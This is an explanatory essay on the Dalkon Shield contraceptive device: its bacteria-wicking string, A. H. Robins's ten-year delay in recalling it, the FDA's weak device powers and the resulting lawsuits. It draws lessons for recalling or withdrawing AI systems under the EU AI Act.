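# The Dalkon Shield and AI recalls: what one faulty contraceptive device suggests about withdrawing an AI system and keeping public trust

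## What a recall is, and how intrauterine devices were sold in 1970

The Dalkon Shield was a plastic contraceptive device, worn inside the womb, that the A. H. Robins Company sold in the United States from 1971 to 1974. Its tail string could carry bacteria into the womb, and some of the women who became pregnant while wearing it died of infection. Robins stopped selling the device in 1974 but took another ten years to recall it. Other intrauterine devices (IUDs) did not have the same string, yet nearly all of them disappeared from the American market too. In the 1970s nearly 10% of American women who used contraception used an IUD. By 2002 fewer than 1% did, the lowest rate in any developed country, as the epidemiologist David Hubacher reported in *The Checkered History and Bright Future of Intrauterine Contraception*.

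Why did one faulty intrauterine device damage the whole category for decades, and could the failure of one AI system do the same to other AI systems? An AI developer may also have to withdraw a product that people are using, when the public does not follow the differences between models.

Two differences limit the comparison. First, a clinician has to remove an IUD from each patient individually, while many AI systems run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change or disable them for everyone at once. Second, the Shield's string was the same in every unit and a laboratory could examine it, but an AI system's behaviour varies with each use. Under the European Union's legal definition, such a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A model may give thousands of people harmless answers and one person a dangerous answer that an investigator can't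 reproduce. This makes it harder to prove a fault and to show that a rival's model is free of it, whereas a gynaecologist could look at another IUD's string.

### The American market in 1970

An IUD is a small piece of plastic or metal that a clinician places in the womb, where it can stay for years. It works mainly by interfering with sperm and eggs, according to the Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research organisation. Many models have a string that hangs through the cervix, so the woman can check the device is still there and the clinician can pull it out. Modern versions date from around 1960, when designers turned to plastics that straighten for insertion and spring back into shape.

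The best contemporary account of intrauterine devices (IUDs) is the *Report on Intrauterine Contraceptive Devices* (1968), which an advisory committee of physicians wrote for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medicines. The committee found that 1.5 to 3 in every 100 women using the most successful models became pregnant in the first year. The pill was more effective in theory, but the difference was small in practice because a woman with an IUD had nothing to remember. About 80% of users still had the device after one year, 70% after two and, based on less data, about half after five.

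The committee also found that about 2.5% of IUD users developed pelvic inflammatory disease (PID) in their first year, and about 1.5% in their second. PID is an infection of the womb, fallopian tubes or ovaries that can cause infertility. Deaths might reach 0.2 per 10,000 insertions. Some women with IUDs were therefore falling ill before the Shield existed, and women without IUDs contracted PID as well. Anyone estimating the Shield's harm would later have to subtract these background cases.

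Sales grew despite all this. The main manufacturers had distributed nearly 250,000 devices in the United States by September 1964 and about 3 million by January 1968.

In January 1970 Senator Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin opened hearings on whether doctors and manufacturers were telling women enough about the risks of the pill, which some nine million American women were taking. Critics outnumbered defenders by seven to one on the witness list, according to Time's report that month, *The Pill on Trial*. The first witness was Hugh Davis, an obstetrician at Johns Hopkins University, who argued that the synthetic hormones in the pill had caused breast cancer in at least five species of animals. Time's reporter objected that a substance can cause cancer in animals without causing it in people, and mentioned that Davis was one of the inventors of an intrauterine device not yet on the market.

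According to Hubacher, many women gave up the pill after the hearings and took up the heavily advertised Shield or another IUD. This is plausible, because Jones and colleagues found that in those years women stopped using a method at rising rates for five or six months after an unfavourable news story about it. Demand for IUDs was already growing before the hearings, since distribution had increased twelvefold in the few years before 1968. *Trends in Contraceptive Practice* (Mosher and Westoff, 1982) compared national surveys of married couples from 1965, 1973 and 1976. It found that the IUD's share of contraceptive users rose between 1965 and 1973 and then levelled off, but an eight-year gap is too wide to isolate the effect of the hearings in 1970.

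The hearings probably changed who was using IUDs. Hubacher argues that many of the women who switched from the pill were poor candidates for an IUD because they were at risk of sexually transmitted infections. The pill may have given them some protection against pelvic inflammatory disease, while an IUD gave them none and the Shield increased their risk.

### Drugs needed approval and devices did not

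In 1970, a company needed FDA approval to sell a new contraceptive pill but not to sell a new plastic IUD. This difference came from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, whose history the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) describes. Early drafts of the Act required no review of drugs or devices before sale. Shortly before Congress voted, a liquid medicine made with a toxic solvent killed about 100 people. Congress responded by adding a safety review, but only for new drugs. In 1962, it began requiring manufacturers to get the FDA's positive approval and to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe.

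The FDA could act against a device only after something had gone wrong. If it found a device "adulterated" (made in insanitary conditions, for example) or "misbranded" (wrongly labelled), it could seize the goods, ask a court to stop the manufacturer, or recommend a prosecution. The 1938 Act gave it no power to order a recall. In 1970, a single professional in its Bureau of Drugs handled every question about devices.

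The FDA's one way around the gap was to treat a device as a drug, since the Act's definitions of the two overlapped. In the late 1960s it persuaded the courts that it could do this for certain devices, including a nylon loop for tying off blood vessels during surgery. It later classified contact lenses, injectable silicone and bone cement as drugs too. It had not classified the Shield as a drug by January 1975, when the consumer group Public Citizen (1975) wrote to the FDA's commissioner asking the agency to declare all IUDs drugs and so require full safety testing.

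Some later histories obscure this point. *LARC methods* (Shoupe, 2016), a review of long-acting contraceptives, dates the FDA's approval of IUDs to 1968. That is actually the year of the advisory committee's report, which judged the devices safe and effective but had no legal force. Its preface states that the FDA had "no direct responsibility" for IUDs. The report also lists the few designs that researchers had tested adequately by early 1968 and adds that manufacturers were already making others.

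In September 1970 a government study group under Theodore Cooper, a heart specialist, recommended that the FDA review some devices before sale and examine the newest and most hazardous ones most closely. Congress passed a law requiring such reviews in 1976, two years after Robins stopped selling the Shield.

### Suspension, withdrawal and recall

People use these words loosely, and the differences between them matter a good deal to anyone who already has the product.

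A suspension ends new sales, or new access, and leaves existing units in use. Robins suspended sales of the Shield in mid-1974. By then it had sold more than 2.2 million in the United States, by Shoupe's count, and the suspension did not protect women who were already wearing one. If Shield users kept their devices as long as the women in the 1968 data kept theirs, about half of the women fitted in 1974 would still have had the device in 1979.

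A recall is an effort to remove, disable or repair units of a product that are already in use. For example, a carmaker carries out a recall when it writes to owners and replaces a faulty brake part free of charge.

Withdrawal means taking a product off the market, whether or not a recall follows. In the 1980s, several companies withdrew FDA-approved IUDs at a time when liability insurance for such devices had become almost impossible to buy.

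The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, defines two of these terms in *Article 3*. A recall is any measure that aims at the "return to the provider", "taking out of service" or "disabling the use" of an AI system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is a measure to prevent a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". This meaning of "withdrawal" is narrower than the everyday one and comes close to a suspension. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

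The wording fits some AI products better than others. Under the Act, a "deployer" is a person or body using an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A bank that licenses a credit-scoring system is a deployer, but someone who talks to a chatbot at home is not, even though a recall of that chatbot would affect home users most.

The two legal categories also depend on a supply chain, with some units in the warehouse and others in customers' hands. When a model runs on the developer's servers, there may be no such division. The developer can suspend the service by closing it to new subscribers and leaving current ones alone. Switching the model off ends both new and existing access at once. This is faster than withdrawing an implant, but everyone who relied on the model loses it at the same moment, whereas the suspension of the Shield took nothing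 away from the women who had one.

Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, publish the parameters for download. They can take down the download page, but they cannot recall copies that people have already saved. European legislators have recognised this difficulty in at least one area of law. In explaining a new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, the 2026 regulation discusses providers that keep "effective control" of a system through a platform or web interface. When users get around a system's safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the regulation gives open-source release as an example.

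### Product liability

Product liability law lets a person claim money from the maker of a product that caused an injury. Lawyers usually argue such a case on more than one ground.

A design defect is a danger in the plan of the product, such as a string that draws bacteria into the womb, so every unit has it even if the factory makes no mistakes. Failure to warn means that the maker knew of a risk, or should have known, and did not tell users or their doctors. Negligence means carelessness, such as skipping tests that a reasonable company would have run. Fraud requires that the maker knowingly deceived people who then relied on what it had told them.

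A claimant who wins receives compensatory damages, which cover losses such as medical bills, lost earnings and pain. A court may add punitive damages to punish the defendant.

The legal scholar Sylvia Law (1997), in *Tort Liability and the Availability of Contraceptive Drugs and Devices*, found that American and European rules on when a drug manufacturer is liable were remarkably similar, but that legal procedure differed greatly. American claimants can hire lawyers who take a share of the winnings and charge no fee for a lost case, and claimants who lose do not normally pay the other side's lawyers. Jurors, rather than judges or expert panels, decide disputed facts, and punitive damages are easier to obtain. Defenders of this system say that without it only the very rich could sue. Critics say it encourages weak claims against wealthy companies and discourages them from developing new products.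 Both arguments are relevant to the IUD because American women could sue Robins in great numbers but also lost almost every alternative to the Shield.

The claimant must also prove that the product caused their particular injury. Each side calls expert witnesses, the judge decides which of them the jury may hear, and the jury decides whether the claimant has proved it. This was difficult for PID because many women without an IUD also contract it. It may be even harder for an AI system, because the claimant has to connect the injury to particular outputs that the system might not produce again.

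Several of these claims depend on what the company knew and when. A manufacturer that investigates a suspected fault therefore creates documents that claimants can later use. But one that knows of a danger and stays silent risks claims of failure to warn and fraud, and perhaps punitive damages. Company lawyers may see the risk of investigating more clearly than the risk of staying silent, because it arises sooner.

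### Incident reports and spillover

An incident report is a notice from a manufacturer or developer to a regulator, users or the public that its product has caused or nearly caused harm. The EU AI Act uses a narrower term, "serious incident", for a malfunction or other event that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition excludes near misses. In 1970, incident reports to the FDA were not yet compulsory for medical devices. Cooper's group proposed making them compulsory that September, among several other proposals.

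Spillover is a change in trust in, or use of, other products after one product fails. The National Academies' *The Translators*, a history of the contraceptive industry, describes how the lawsuits against Robins "spilled over" onto other IUDs and the pill. Spillover can also help a competitor, as in 1970, when bad news about the pill led women to turn to IUDs. A few years later, bad news about one IUD drove women away from the others.

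This is probably because people sort products into kinds. Women worried about the pill's hormones saw a plastic IUD as a different kind of product, but those worried about the Shield saw other IUDs as the same kind and had no easy way to learn that their strings were different from the Shield's. Users of a failed AI model might similarly switch to a competitor's model, or they might conclude that the problem is AI in general.

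## The Dalkon Shield's defect and the ten-year delay in recalling it

The Shield's shape made it hard to pull out, so it had a different string from other IUDs. Robins bought the rights to the device in June 1970, and within three weeks a manager there warned colleagues that the string might draw up fluid. The company first offered to pay for removals in October 1984.

Most of the evidence about the delay comes from lawsuits. In *Tetuan v. A.H. Robins Co* (1987), Justice Allegrucci of the Kansas Supreme Court quoted the company's internal memos at length while upholding a jury's award to Loretta Tetuan, who had lost her womb, fallopian tubes and ovaries after an infection. His account favours Tetuan because an appeal court reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the side that won when deciding whether it supports the verdict. The jury had also heard a former company lawyer testify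 that Robins burned documents about the device's string, which the company denied.

Matsch (1984) decided twelve women's claims without a jury in *Hawkinson v. A.H. Robins Co., Inc*, a federal case in Colorado, and so had to choose between the two sides' witnesses. Matsch also found the Shield defective, but attributed the company's conduct to recklessness and muddle rather than the deliberate concealment that the Kansas court found.

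### How the string carried bacteria

Hugh Davis, the Johns Hopkins obstetrician who criticised the pill before the Senate in 1970, designed the Shield with the engineer Irwin Lerner. The womb tends to push out a foreign object, so they gave their small plastic oval four fins on each side to hold it in place. The design also pressed more plastic against the womb's lining. According to Matsch, this was deliberate, because the leading theory was that an IUD prevents pregnancy by inflaming the lining.

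The Shield resisted expulsion, which also made it harder to remove. Clinicians had to pull harder on its string than on that of any other IUD, so the string had to be stronger. It was made of a surgical suture material with 200 to 400 fine filaments inside a nylon sheath that was open at both ends, whereas other IUDs had a single solid thread.

Liquid climbs through the narrow gaps between the filaments in the Shield's string by capillary action, as oil climbs a lamp wick. One end of the string hung in the vagina, where bacteria normally live, and the other was in the womb. The cervix lies between them, and a plug of mucus there usually stops bacteria and kills many of them. The sheath kept this mucus out of the string, so bacteria inside could bypass the barrier that those on the outside had to get through.

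The string's sheath also decayed. Robins told doctors that body tissues did not dissolve the Shield's plastic, but the string was nylon, which breaks down in the body. Daniel Roberts, an expert witness in the Kansas trial, examined strings taken from users and found that every sheath had partly or completely disintegrated. Bacteria could leave through the holes, above the mucus that should have stopped them, which would have made the device more dangerous the longer a woman wore it.

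In 1974 Judith Haber, a microbiologist working at Robins's request, found bacteria on every used Dalkon Shield string she examined and significant growth on 45% of them. Robins later criticised her methods, although one of its employees, Robert Tankersley, had designed the procedure. In laboratory tests in 1983, Harvey Bank found that a fluid about as thick as vaginal fluid travelled the whole length of the Shield's string in about 90 minutes. The fluid did not move through single-thread strings, or through multifilament strings with heat-sealed ends. Bank testified that anyone with the proper equipment could have done these experiments.

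In Tankersley's own tests for Robins, however, bacteria climbed the string to a maximum height and then fell back, though in one sample they may have travelled the whole way. He saw no essential difference between the Shield's string and a single thread. Matsch found definite flaws in the testing. Howard Tatum, who made the case for wicking in a 1975 article in a leading medical journal, also had an interest in the outcome because he had invented a competing IUD.

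Wicking was probably only part of the explanation. Matsch thought that the Shield's shape inflamed the womb more than other IUDs did, which weakened the womb's resistance to infection, and that bacteria could also enter during insertion. The plaintiffs' experts suggested that the fins wounded the lining and gave bacteria places to grow. In 1975, Public Citizen also doubted that the string alone was to blame. If they were right, sealing the string would have made the Shield safer, but not necessarily as safe as other IUDs.

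### The study behind the 1.1% claim

In February 1970, Davis reported in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* that 640 women who had worn the Shield had a pregnancy rate of 1.1% a year. Robins built its advertising on that figure. The FDA's advisory committee had put the rate for the most successful IUDs at 1.5% to 3%, so the Shield looked like the best IUD available and nearly as good as the pill.

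The article did not state how long the women had taken part. Later reviewers put the average at about five months, which is too short to support the claim. Researchers measure contraceptive failure in woman-years, where one woman-year is one woman using a method for a year or two women using it for six months each. At an average of five months, 640 women contribute about 267 woman-years. A rate of 1.1 pregnancies per 100 woman-years would therefore mean roughly three pregnancies. Each further pregnancy would have raised the annual rate by about 0.37 percentage points, so three more would have doubled it.

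Three pregnancies in 267 woman-years is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 3.3 per 100 woman-years, which covers the committee's whole range for other successful IUDs. With so few pregnancies, Davis's study could not have shown that the Shield was better, even if he had counted every pregnancy correctly.

The study had other faults. Thomas Downs, a biostatistician who testified in the Kansas case, pointed out that Davis had not given the women's ages or explained how he chose them. The study had no control group, and Davis took the rates for other IUDs from other people's research. According to Public Citizen, he also left out that he had told the women to use contraceptive foam from day 10 to day 17 of the menstrual cycle, around when they were most likely to conceive. His figure therefore reflected the combined effect of the Shield and a spermicide.

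Davis also did not tell readers that he would profit from the device. An agreement made in June 1968, two months before he began fitting Shields at the Johns Hopkins clinic, entitled him to 5% of sales. After Robins bought the rights, he shared in a 10% royalty and earned $20,000 a year as a consultant.

Robins had reason to doubt the 1.1% figure before the purchase. Its medical director, Frederick Clark, visited Davis in Baltimore on 8 June 1970, and in a memo dated the next day he recorded 26 pregnancies among 832 insertions over 14 months, or 3.1%. The annual rate had to be higher because many of the women had worn the device for only part of that period. Allegrucci put the minimum at 5.3%, nearly five times the published rate.

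Assuming that Davis fitted the women at a steady pace over 14 months gives almost the same number. They would have averaged seven months of use, or about 485 woman-years in total, and 26 pregnancies in that time is a rate of 5.4 per 100 woman-years. "Minimum" may be too strong, because the rate would be lower if he fitted most of the women early. But even if he had fitted all 832 on the first day and none had dropped out, the rate would have been 2.7, more than twice what Robins later advertised.

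Clark's colleagues also had doubts. On 11 June Jack Freund, the company's most senior physician, questioned Davis's figures and called for more studies of effectiveness and safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Right Question* (1985). Davis had advised Clark that the buyer "must move fast", and Robins bought the Shield on 12 June for $750,000 plus the royalty. The company had no gynaecologist on its staff and had never sold a contraceptive. It did not test the Shield for safety before national sales began in January 1971, and it changed the device's size and shape without announcing this to doctors.

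Each Shield cost about 30 cents to make and sold for $4.35. Salespeople gave doctors hundreds of thousands of reprints of Davis's article that omitted the original label "Current Investigation," which marked the work as preliminary. Robins estimated that 56% of the IUDs American doctors inserted in the first year of sales were Shields.

In its defence, Robins could point out that the law required no testing and that a respected journal had published the study. It also revised its claims. By July 1972 it labelled the device about 98% effective, and in October 1973 it told doctors that studies had found pregnancy rates from 0.5 to 5.1. Other researchers were by then finding worse results, with three studies from 1973 and 1974 putting the rate at 4.7, 6 and 10.1 per 100 woman-years.

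The two courts disagreed about what Robins knew. Allegrucci wrote that the company knew the 1.1% rate was false and misleading. Matsch concluded that Robins did not know its claims were false when sales began, but made them with "reckless ignorance". He also concluded that Clark's numbers had caused no concern at the company, which is hard to accept given Freund's memo. At the least, a senior physician had questioned the main selling point, and Robins advertised it without finding out whether he was right.

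### Warnings about the string

On 29 June 1970, 17 days after the purchase, the product's coordinator, R. W. Nickless, wrote that the string needed "a careful review" because Lerner had reported a "wicking" tendency. He intended the memo for many departments. Mokhiber (1987), in *The Dalkon Shield*, wrote that almost 40 executives received it, but dated it to December.

The warning that later became best known came from Wayne Crowder, a quality control supervisor at Chap Stick, the Robins subsidiary that assembled the Shield. In March 1971 he suggested to Lerner that melting the ends of the string would keep out moisture and bacteria. That June he put one end of a string in a beaker of water, and several hours later he could squeeze water out of the other end. In July he described the test to Chap Stick's president, Daniel French, and used a cigarette lighter to show how to seal the string.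 French replied that this would cost too much and that Robins would not accept changes to production at that point. According to Mokhiber, Crowder told his supervisor that his conscience would not let him keep quiet, and the supervisor answered that Crowder's conscience did not pay his salary.

Crowder's written memo was less direct, and someone who read only the memo could have taken it for a production complaint. It mainly concerned the stiffness of the string, which made the string hard to tie and had injured some users' partners. Crowder argued that the sheath was pointless if water got inside, and proposed a braided nylon string instead. That might have been no safer. Lerner later told a Robins manager that he had rejected a braided string of nylon and dacron because bacteria grew in the gaps.

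But French did raise the medical point by telephone with Ellen Preston, the Robins physician who monitored reports of harm from the Shield. On 9 August 1971 she wrote to Clark that if the string's open ends drew up water, they would also draw up body fluids containing bacteria. Clark told French that his department did not normally deal with raw materials or production problems. In September Robins rejected changes to the string because orders exceeded supply.

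Matsch saw Clark's reply as typical of a company in which each department passed on part of the information and nobody put it together. The microbiologists had the equipment to test Preston's idea, but nobody asked them to. Tankersley's section did no bacteriological safety study of the string in the four years that Robins sold the Shield in the United States.

Robins began looking for another string in 1972. It tried several materials, including a more expensive Teflon one, but never used any of them in a Shield it sold. At a medical meeting that April, a speaker said it was well known that certain types of string caused pelvic inflammatory disease. Davis replied that this was true of braided strings and that a sheathed string gave no trouble. A Robins manager who was present praised Davis for putting the speaker "down hard". By then the company had known for ten months that fluid got inside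 the sheath.

Two months later, in June 1972, Thad Earl wrote to Robins that six of his patients had become pregnant while wearing the Shield. Earl was an Ohio physician who had held a share in the business that sold the device to Robins, and had then promoted it at medical meetings as a paid consultant. He had removed it from one of the six, who carried her baby to term. The other five miscarried and became septic. Earl wrote that other physicians were seeing the same thing, that it was "hazardous to leave the device in", and that Robins should compare his cases with those of other investigators.

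Earl acknowledged that six pregnancies were too few to establish a rate. But he had a financial reason to think well of the Shield, which made his report more credible, and his remedy cost almost nothing. Nobody at Robins followed up his report. According to an unsigned company report of August 1974, staff had "inadvertently overlooked" his cases until then. Matsch offered some support for this explanation. Earl had described the cases on the third page of a letter that also covered insertion technique, and his consultancy had just ended.

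Other doctors wrote in, including Russel Thomsen, an army obstetrician. In December 1972 he estimated the long-term pregnancy rate at about 10% and suggested that Robins withdraw the Shield until it could establish that the device was safe. Preston usually maintained that such complaints lacked documentation. When a colleague asked her in April 1973 about a rumour of septic abortions among Shield users, she replied that she saw no reason why the Shield should cause more PID than other IUDs, and that none of the doctors who believed it did had sent her evidence. Yet that year, while faulting critics for lacking evidence, she declined to spend much money on analysing Shield data that she expected to be unfavourable.

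The company eventually received reports of 250 septic abortions among Shield users and 39 among users of other IUDs. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because doctors are more likely to write to a manufacturer about its own product. The FDA's figures allow a better comparison. By January 1975 the agency knew of 291 infected miscarriages among IUD users, 223 of them in women wearing a Shield. Public Citizen estimated that the Shield made up only about a third of the IUDs in use.

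In October 1973 Robins warned doctors, though not prominently, in a paragraph added to its reference card for physicians. The paragraph reported fatal infections among pregnant users and advised "serious consideration" of removing the device. Not every doctor acted on it. When Janette Hawkinson, one of the Colorado plaintiffs, became pregnant with a Shield in place in March 1974, her doctor told her to expect to carry the baby to term without having the device removed.

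By early 1974 the company knew that C. D. Christian, an obstetrician at the University of Arizona, was about to publish an article on deaths among pregnant Shield users. In February it invited physicians to a conference on septic abortion and IUDs. According to Allegrucci, the company did not tell them about wicking, its search for a new string or Earl's letter. The physicians therefore discussed a cluster of infections without knowing the most plausible explanation, and were less likely to ask whether women who were not pregnant were also in danger.

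### The first letter and the suspension

The conference persuaded Robins to write to doctors. On 8 May 1974 Clark sent a "Dear Doctor" letter, the usual way for a drug company to warn the profession. He reported 36 septic abortions, four of them fatal, and estimated that 2.2 million Shields had been in use. He advised doctors to remove the device as soon as they confirmed a pregnancy, if pulling the string would bring it out. If it would not come out, they should consider offering an abortion and watch closely for infection in any woman who refused. Earl had advised Robins almost two years earlier that the device should be removed early in pregnancy.

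Robins said in a press release that there was "insufficient information" to show that the Shield caused septic abortions. The 36 reports from so many users did not prove causation on their own, but some of the information was missing because Robins had not tested the string.

Later that month FDA officials asked Robins to stop distributing the Shield until an advisory committee could meet in June, but the company refused. Mintz (1986), in *A Crime Against Women*, linked the refusal to a company memo of 24 May, which recorded a legal opinion that taking the Shield off the market would be a "confession of liability" and would lose Robins many of its pending lawsuits. The opinion came from Roger Tuttle, the staff lawyer in charge of those cases. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had also advised executives to let the product "die slowly". By 1985 he was ashamed of this advice, and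 said the company had not told him many things at the time.

Tuttle was advising Robins on the lawsuits it already had, and for those his advice makes sense, since claimants could present a withdrawal to a jury as an admission. But a decision to continue sales also affected future lawsuits, because every woman who received a Shield after May 1974, or kept one in place, might become another claimant.

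In June, the FDA's committee on devices voted 5 to 0, with two abstentions, that the Shield carried a greater risk of septic abortion than other IUDs, and 4 to 3 that Robins should take it off the market. FDA officials then proposed that the company recall all Shields that doctors had not yet implanted. If it refused, the agency would declare the Shield a health hazard and seek a court order. A second committee also favoured withdrawal, by 4 to 2, but gave no reasons. The officials decided that this advice was too weak to support a charge of hazard in court, and dropped the recall. Even their strongest proposal would not have covered the Shields that women were already wearing.

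Robins offered to suspend sales, and the FDA's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, accepted on 26 June. By then the count had risen to seven fatal septic abortions and 103 others. The company told distributors "This is NOT A RECALL" and said it was only suspending sales, which it expected to resume in late August. When the Washington Post used the word "recall" that month, the company's head of public affairs called the word "dangerous" in a memo and noted that later coverage had corrected the error.

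Robins also announced that neither it nor the FDA had any reason to believe that women using the Shield successfully should have it removed. This was the company's best defence for leaving the device in place, and for several years it could claim that most doctors agreed. Removing a Shield could be painful and might injure the cervix, and the woman would then need another contraceptive. Waiting until a user became pregnant was reasonable if the danger arose only in pregnancy, but every user was at risk if the string was drawing bacteria into the womb all the time. Doctors had to judge which was true without having seen the company's memos about the string.

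That October, Clark told colleagues that neither the critics nor Robins could prove whether the string had caused the septic abortions. In November a physician at the company's English subsidiary asked by telex why Robins did not simply heat-seal the ends of the string, as Crowder had proposed in 1971. Preston wrote back that sealing would have been "a good thing to have done 4 years ago", but that it was now too late and the company needed to abandon the multifilament string.

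An FDA advisory committee recommended at the end of October that the suspension continue until there was better evidence. The agency nevertheless allowed sales to resume in December, on condition that Robins did more studies and kept a register of the doctors who inserted the device. One committee member, Emanuel Friedman, resigned in protest. Robins planned to give the new version a single-strand string. Under this plan, new customers would have received a safer string while existing users kept the old one. But in August 1975 Robins gave up the plan and declared the Shield safe and effective "when properly used".

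### Sales in other countries

Robins distributed about 1.71 million Shields in 79 countries outside the United States. In June 1974 it estimated that doctors had implanted between 800,000 and one million of them. Several hundred thousand more were therefore still on shelves or not yet shipped when American sales stopped, and recalling stocks could have kept these out of use.

Instead, the company went on distributing Shields abroad for up to nine months, according to Mintz. Claiborne Robins, its chief executive at the time of the suspension, testified in 1984 that specific governments had requested them. When asked how he knew, he said he thought he had seen a memo but could not remember when or where. In November 1974 the company advertised in an Australian and New Zealand medical journal that the Shield was more effective than other IUDs. It based this claim on Davis's 1.1% pregnancy rate,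 which someone at the company had called "not valid" in a memo the year before.

The American government's aid agency had bought more than 697,000 Shields for use in poorer countries. A septic abortion was more dangerous there because a woman might have no doctor or antibiotics within reach. In El Salvador, some clinics were still inserting the device in 1980.

### The removal letters of 1980 and 1984

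Loretta Tetuan was one of the women the suspension did not help. Her doctor had fitted her Shield in September 1971 without telling her the brand, so she would not have recognised a news story about it as a warning to her. In 1978 she asked him about having it removed. He knew of the company's advice about pregnant women and thought removal might be preferable, but he told her she was unlikely to have trouble after so many years.

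She developed a pelvic infection in September 1979. A second doctor, Darrell Weber, gave her antibiotics and left the Shield in place until March 1980. That June, when she was 28, a surgeon removed her womb, fallopian tubes and ovaries.

Robins argued in court that a warning from the company would have changed nothing, because both doctors already knew from medical journals that IUDs could cause infection. But they knew only about the risk from IUDs in general, not the risk from the Dalkon Shield's string. Weber testified that he would have removed the device at once in 1979 if he had received the information Robins sent out in 1984.

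The company sent its second "Dear Doctor" letter on 25 September 1980, three months after Tetuan's operation. In it Fletcher Owen, the director of medical services, recommended removing the Shield from every remaining user, including women with no symptoms. He cited a slow-growing bacterium, *Actinomyces israelii*, which had infected long-term users of several types of IUD, and did not mention the string. Research suggested replacing plastic devices about every three years, and anyone still wearing a Shield had worn it for longer than that.

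This advice was medically sound but not new. The Shield's first manufacturer had recommended replacing the device after two years because its materials weakened, but Robins had dropped that recommendation from its own literature by November 1971. The letter also gave doctors little sense of urgency, because Owen had presented removing a Shield as routine maintenance for any old IUD. When women and doctors asked Robins to pay, it refused, and Owen explained that the letter "was not intended to be construed as a 'recall'".

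Outside pressure for a recall grew. The National Women's Health Network, an advocacy group, asked a court for a worldwide recall in 1981 and petitioned the FDA for one in 1983. In February 1984, Miles Lord, a federal judge in Minnesota, told three Robins executives that he had no power to order a recall and urged them to conduct one themselves.

On 26 October 1984 Robins sent its final letter, which advised the removal of every remaining Shield, offered to pay for it, and acknowledged "substantial medical opinion" that continued use might be a serious health hazard. This time the company also addressed women directly, with $4 million of advertising and free telephone lines. More than 16,000 people had called by February 1985, and 4,437 women had filed claims for removals by the end of March. Early in 1983, some FDA officials were confident that probably only hundreds of American women still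 had a Shield. Nobody could know the number without a register of users, and doctors who could have searched their files were not instructed to do so until 1980.

Robins paid for the removals without conceding that the Shield was worse than other IUDs. It told the FDA that "serious scientific questions" remained about whether it was, and the CDC, the American public health agency, noted that earlier studies had found no statistically significant increase in PID among Shield users. Soon after the letter, Owen told a radio audience that wicking was a "red herring". At Tetuan's trial in 1985, a former president of the company testified that the Shield was safe and effective.

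Outside the United States, Robins left the decision to governments. It wrote to the ambassadors and senior health officials of the 79 countries and asked whether a removal programme would be appropriate. By April 1985 it had started programmes in Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and New Zealand was considering one. Eight countries had declined, 16 had only acknowledged the letter, and 51 had not replied. The Los Angeles Times' *Robins Begins Ad Series on Dalkon Claims* (1986) reported that the company began advertising in 91 countries under court supervision in January 1986. The advertisements were meant to tell women that they had until 30 April to file a claim.

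## The lawsuits, the bankruptcy and the claims trust

Loretta Tetuan sued Robins in January 1982, nineteen months after her hysterectomy. Her doctor, Robert Pfuetze, had fitted her Shield in 1971 and reassured her about it in 1978. She had two children and had planned to have more. Her marriage ended after the operation, and she would need synthetic hormones for the rest of her life.

In May 1985, after a nine-week trial, a Kansas jury awarded Tetuan $1.7 million in compensation and $7.5 million in punitive damages. It assigned 84% of the fault to Robins and 16% to her. Robins argued on appeal that the damages were too high, since her medical bills came to only $6,000 and she now earned $4.15 an hour, 40 cents more than before. The Kansas Supreme Court upheld both awards in 1987.

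### Why the jury could find fraud

A fraud claim requires that the plaintiff relied on what the defendant said. Robins argued that Tetuan could not have relied on its statements because she did not know who made her device. Allegrucci answered that a patient relies on her doctor for a prescription device, so deceiving the doctor was enough. Pfuetze had heard Robins's sales pitch and trusted the company to have tested the Shield. He testified that he would never have used the device if he had known that its string could draw up bacteria.

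The trial judge gave the jury two ways to find fraud, and each required stronger evidence than an ordinary negligence claim. The jury could find misrepresentation if Robins had knowingly or recklessly made false claims that led Pfuetze to choose the Shield. It could find concealment if Robins had known at some point while Tetuan was wearing the device that continued use was hazardous, and had failed to give an effective warning. Concealment could therefore apply even if Robins learned of the danger only during the eight years after Pfuetze inserted the Shield.

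Concealment also supported the punitive award, which made up more than four-fifths of the total. Robins objected that it had netted only about $500,000 from the Shield and had stopped selling it ten years before the trial, so there was nothing left to deter. Allegrucci replied that the company had stopped under pressure from the FDA and kept hiding the danger afterwards. He distinguished the case from one about a badly designed product, writing that the jury had punished a "continuous corporate policy of misrepresentation and concealment". If Robins had warned every user in 1974, it would still have owed compensation to women it had already injured, but Tetuan's lawyers would have had little basis for alleging later concealment.

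### Carie Palmer's case

An earlier verdict came in the case of Carie Palmer, and the Supreme Court of Colorado upheld it in *Palmer v. A.H. Robins Co., Inc* (1984). Palmer was 24 when her doctor fitted her with a Shield in January 1973. She conceived that August while wearing it. Her doctor left the device in place because he thought that removing it might cause a miscarriage and that leaving it could do no harm. As late as April 1973, Robins had been advising doctors to leave the device in place if a woman wanted to continue her pregnancy.

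In November Palmer developed what felt like influenza. Within hours of reaching hospital she had a septic abortion and went into shock, and surgeons removed her womb, fallopian tubes and ovaries to save her life. Thad Earl had warned Robins of this danger 17 months earlier, and the company had since received 22 reports of septic abortions among Shield users, one of them fatal.

In July 1979 the jury awarded Palmer $600,000 in compensation and $6.2 million in punitive damages. Unlike Tetuan in a later case, she had not brought a separate fraud claim. Colorado law allowed punitive damages where an injury involved fraud or "wanton and reckless disregard" for the victim, but she had to prove one or the other beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction.

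In a Dalkon Shield case, the Supreme Court of Colorado explained that a manufacturer owes compensation for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it was careful, and could also have to pay punitive damages if it sold the product in flagrant disregard of the people using it. The judges thought the unpredictable size of punitive awards was useful, because a company that could predict them would treat them as another production cost.

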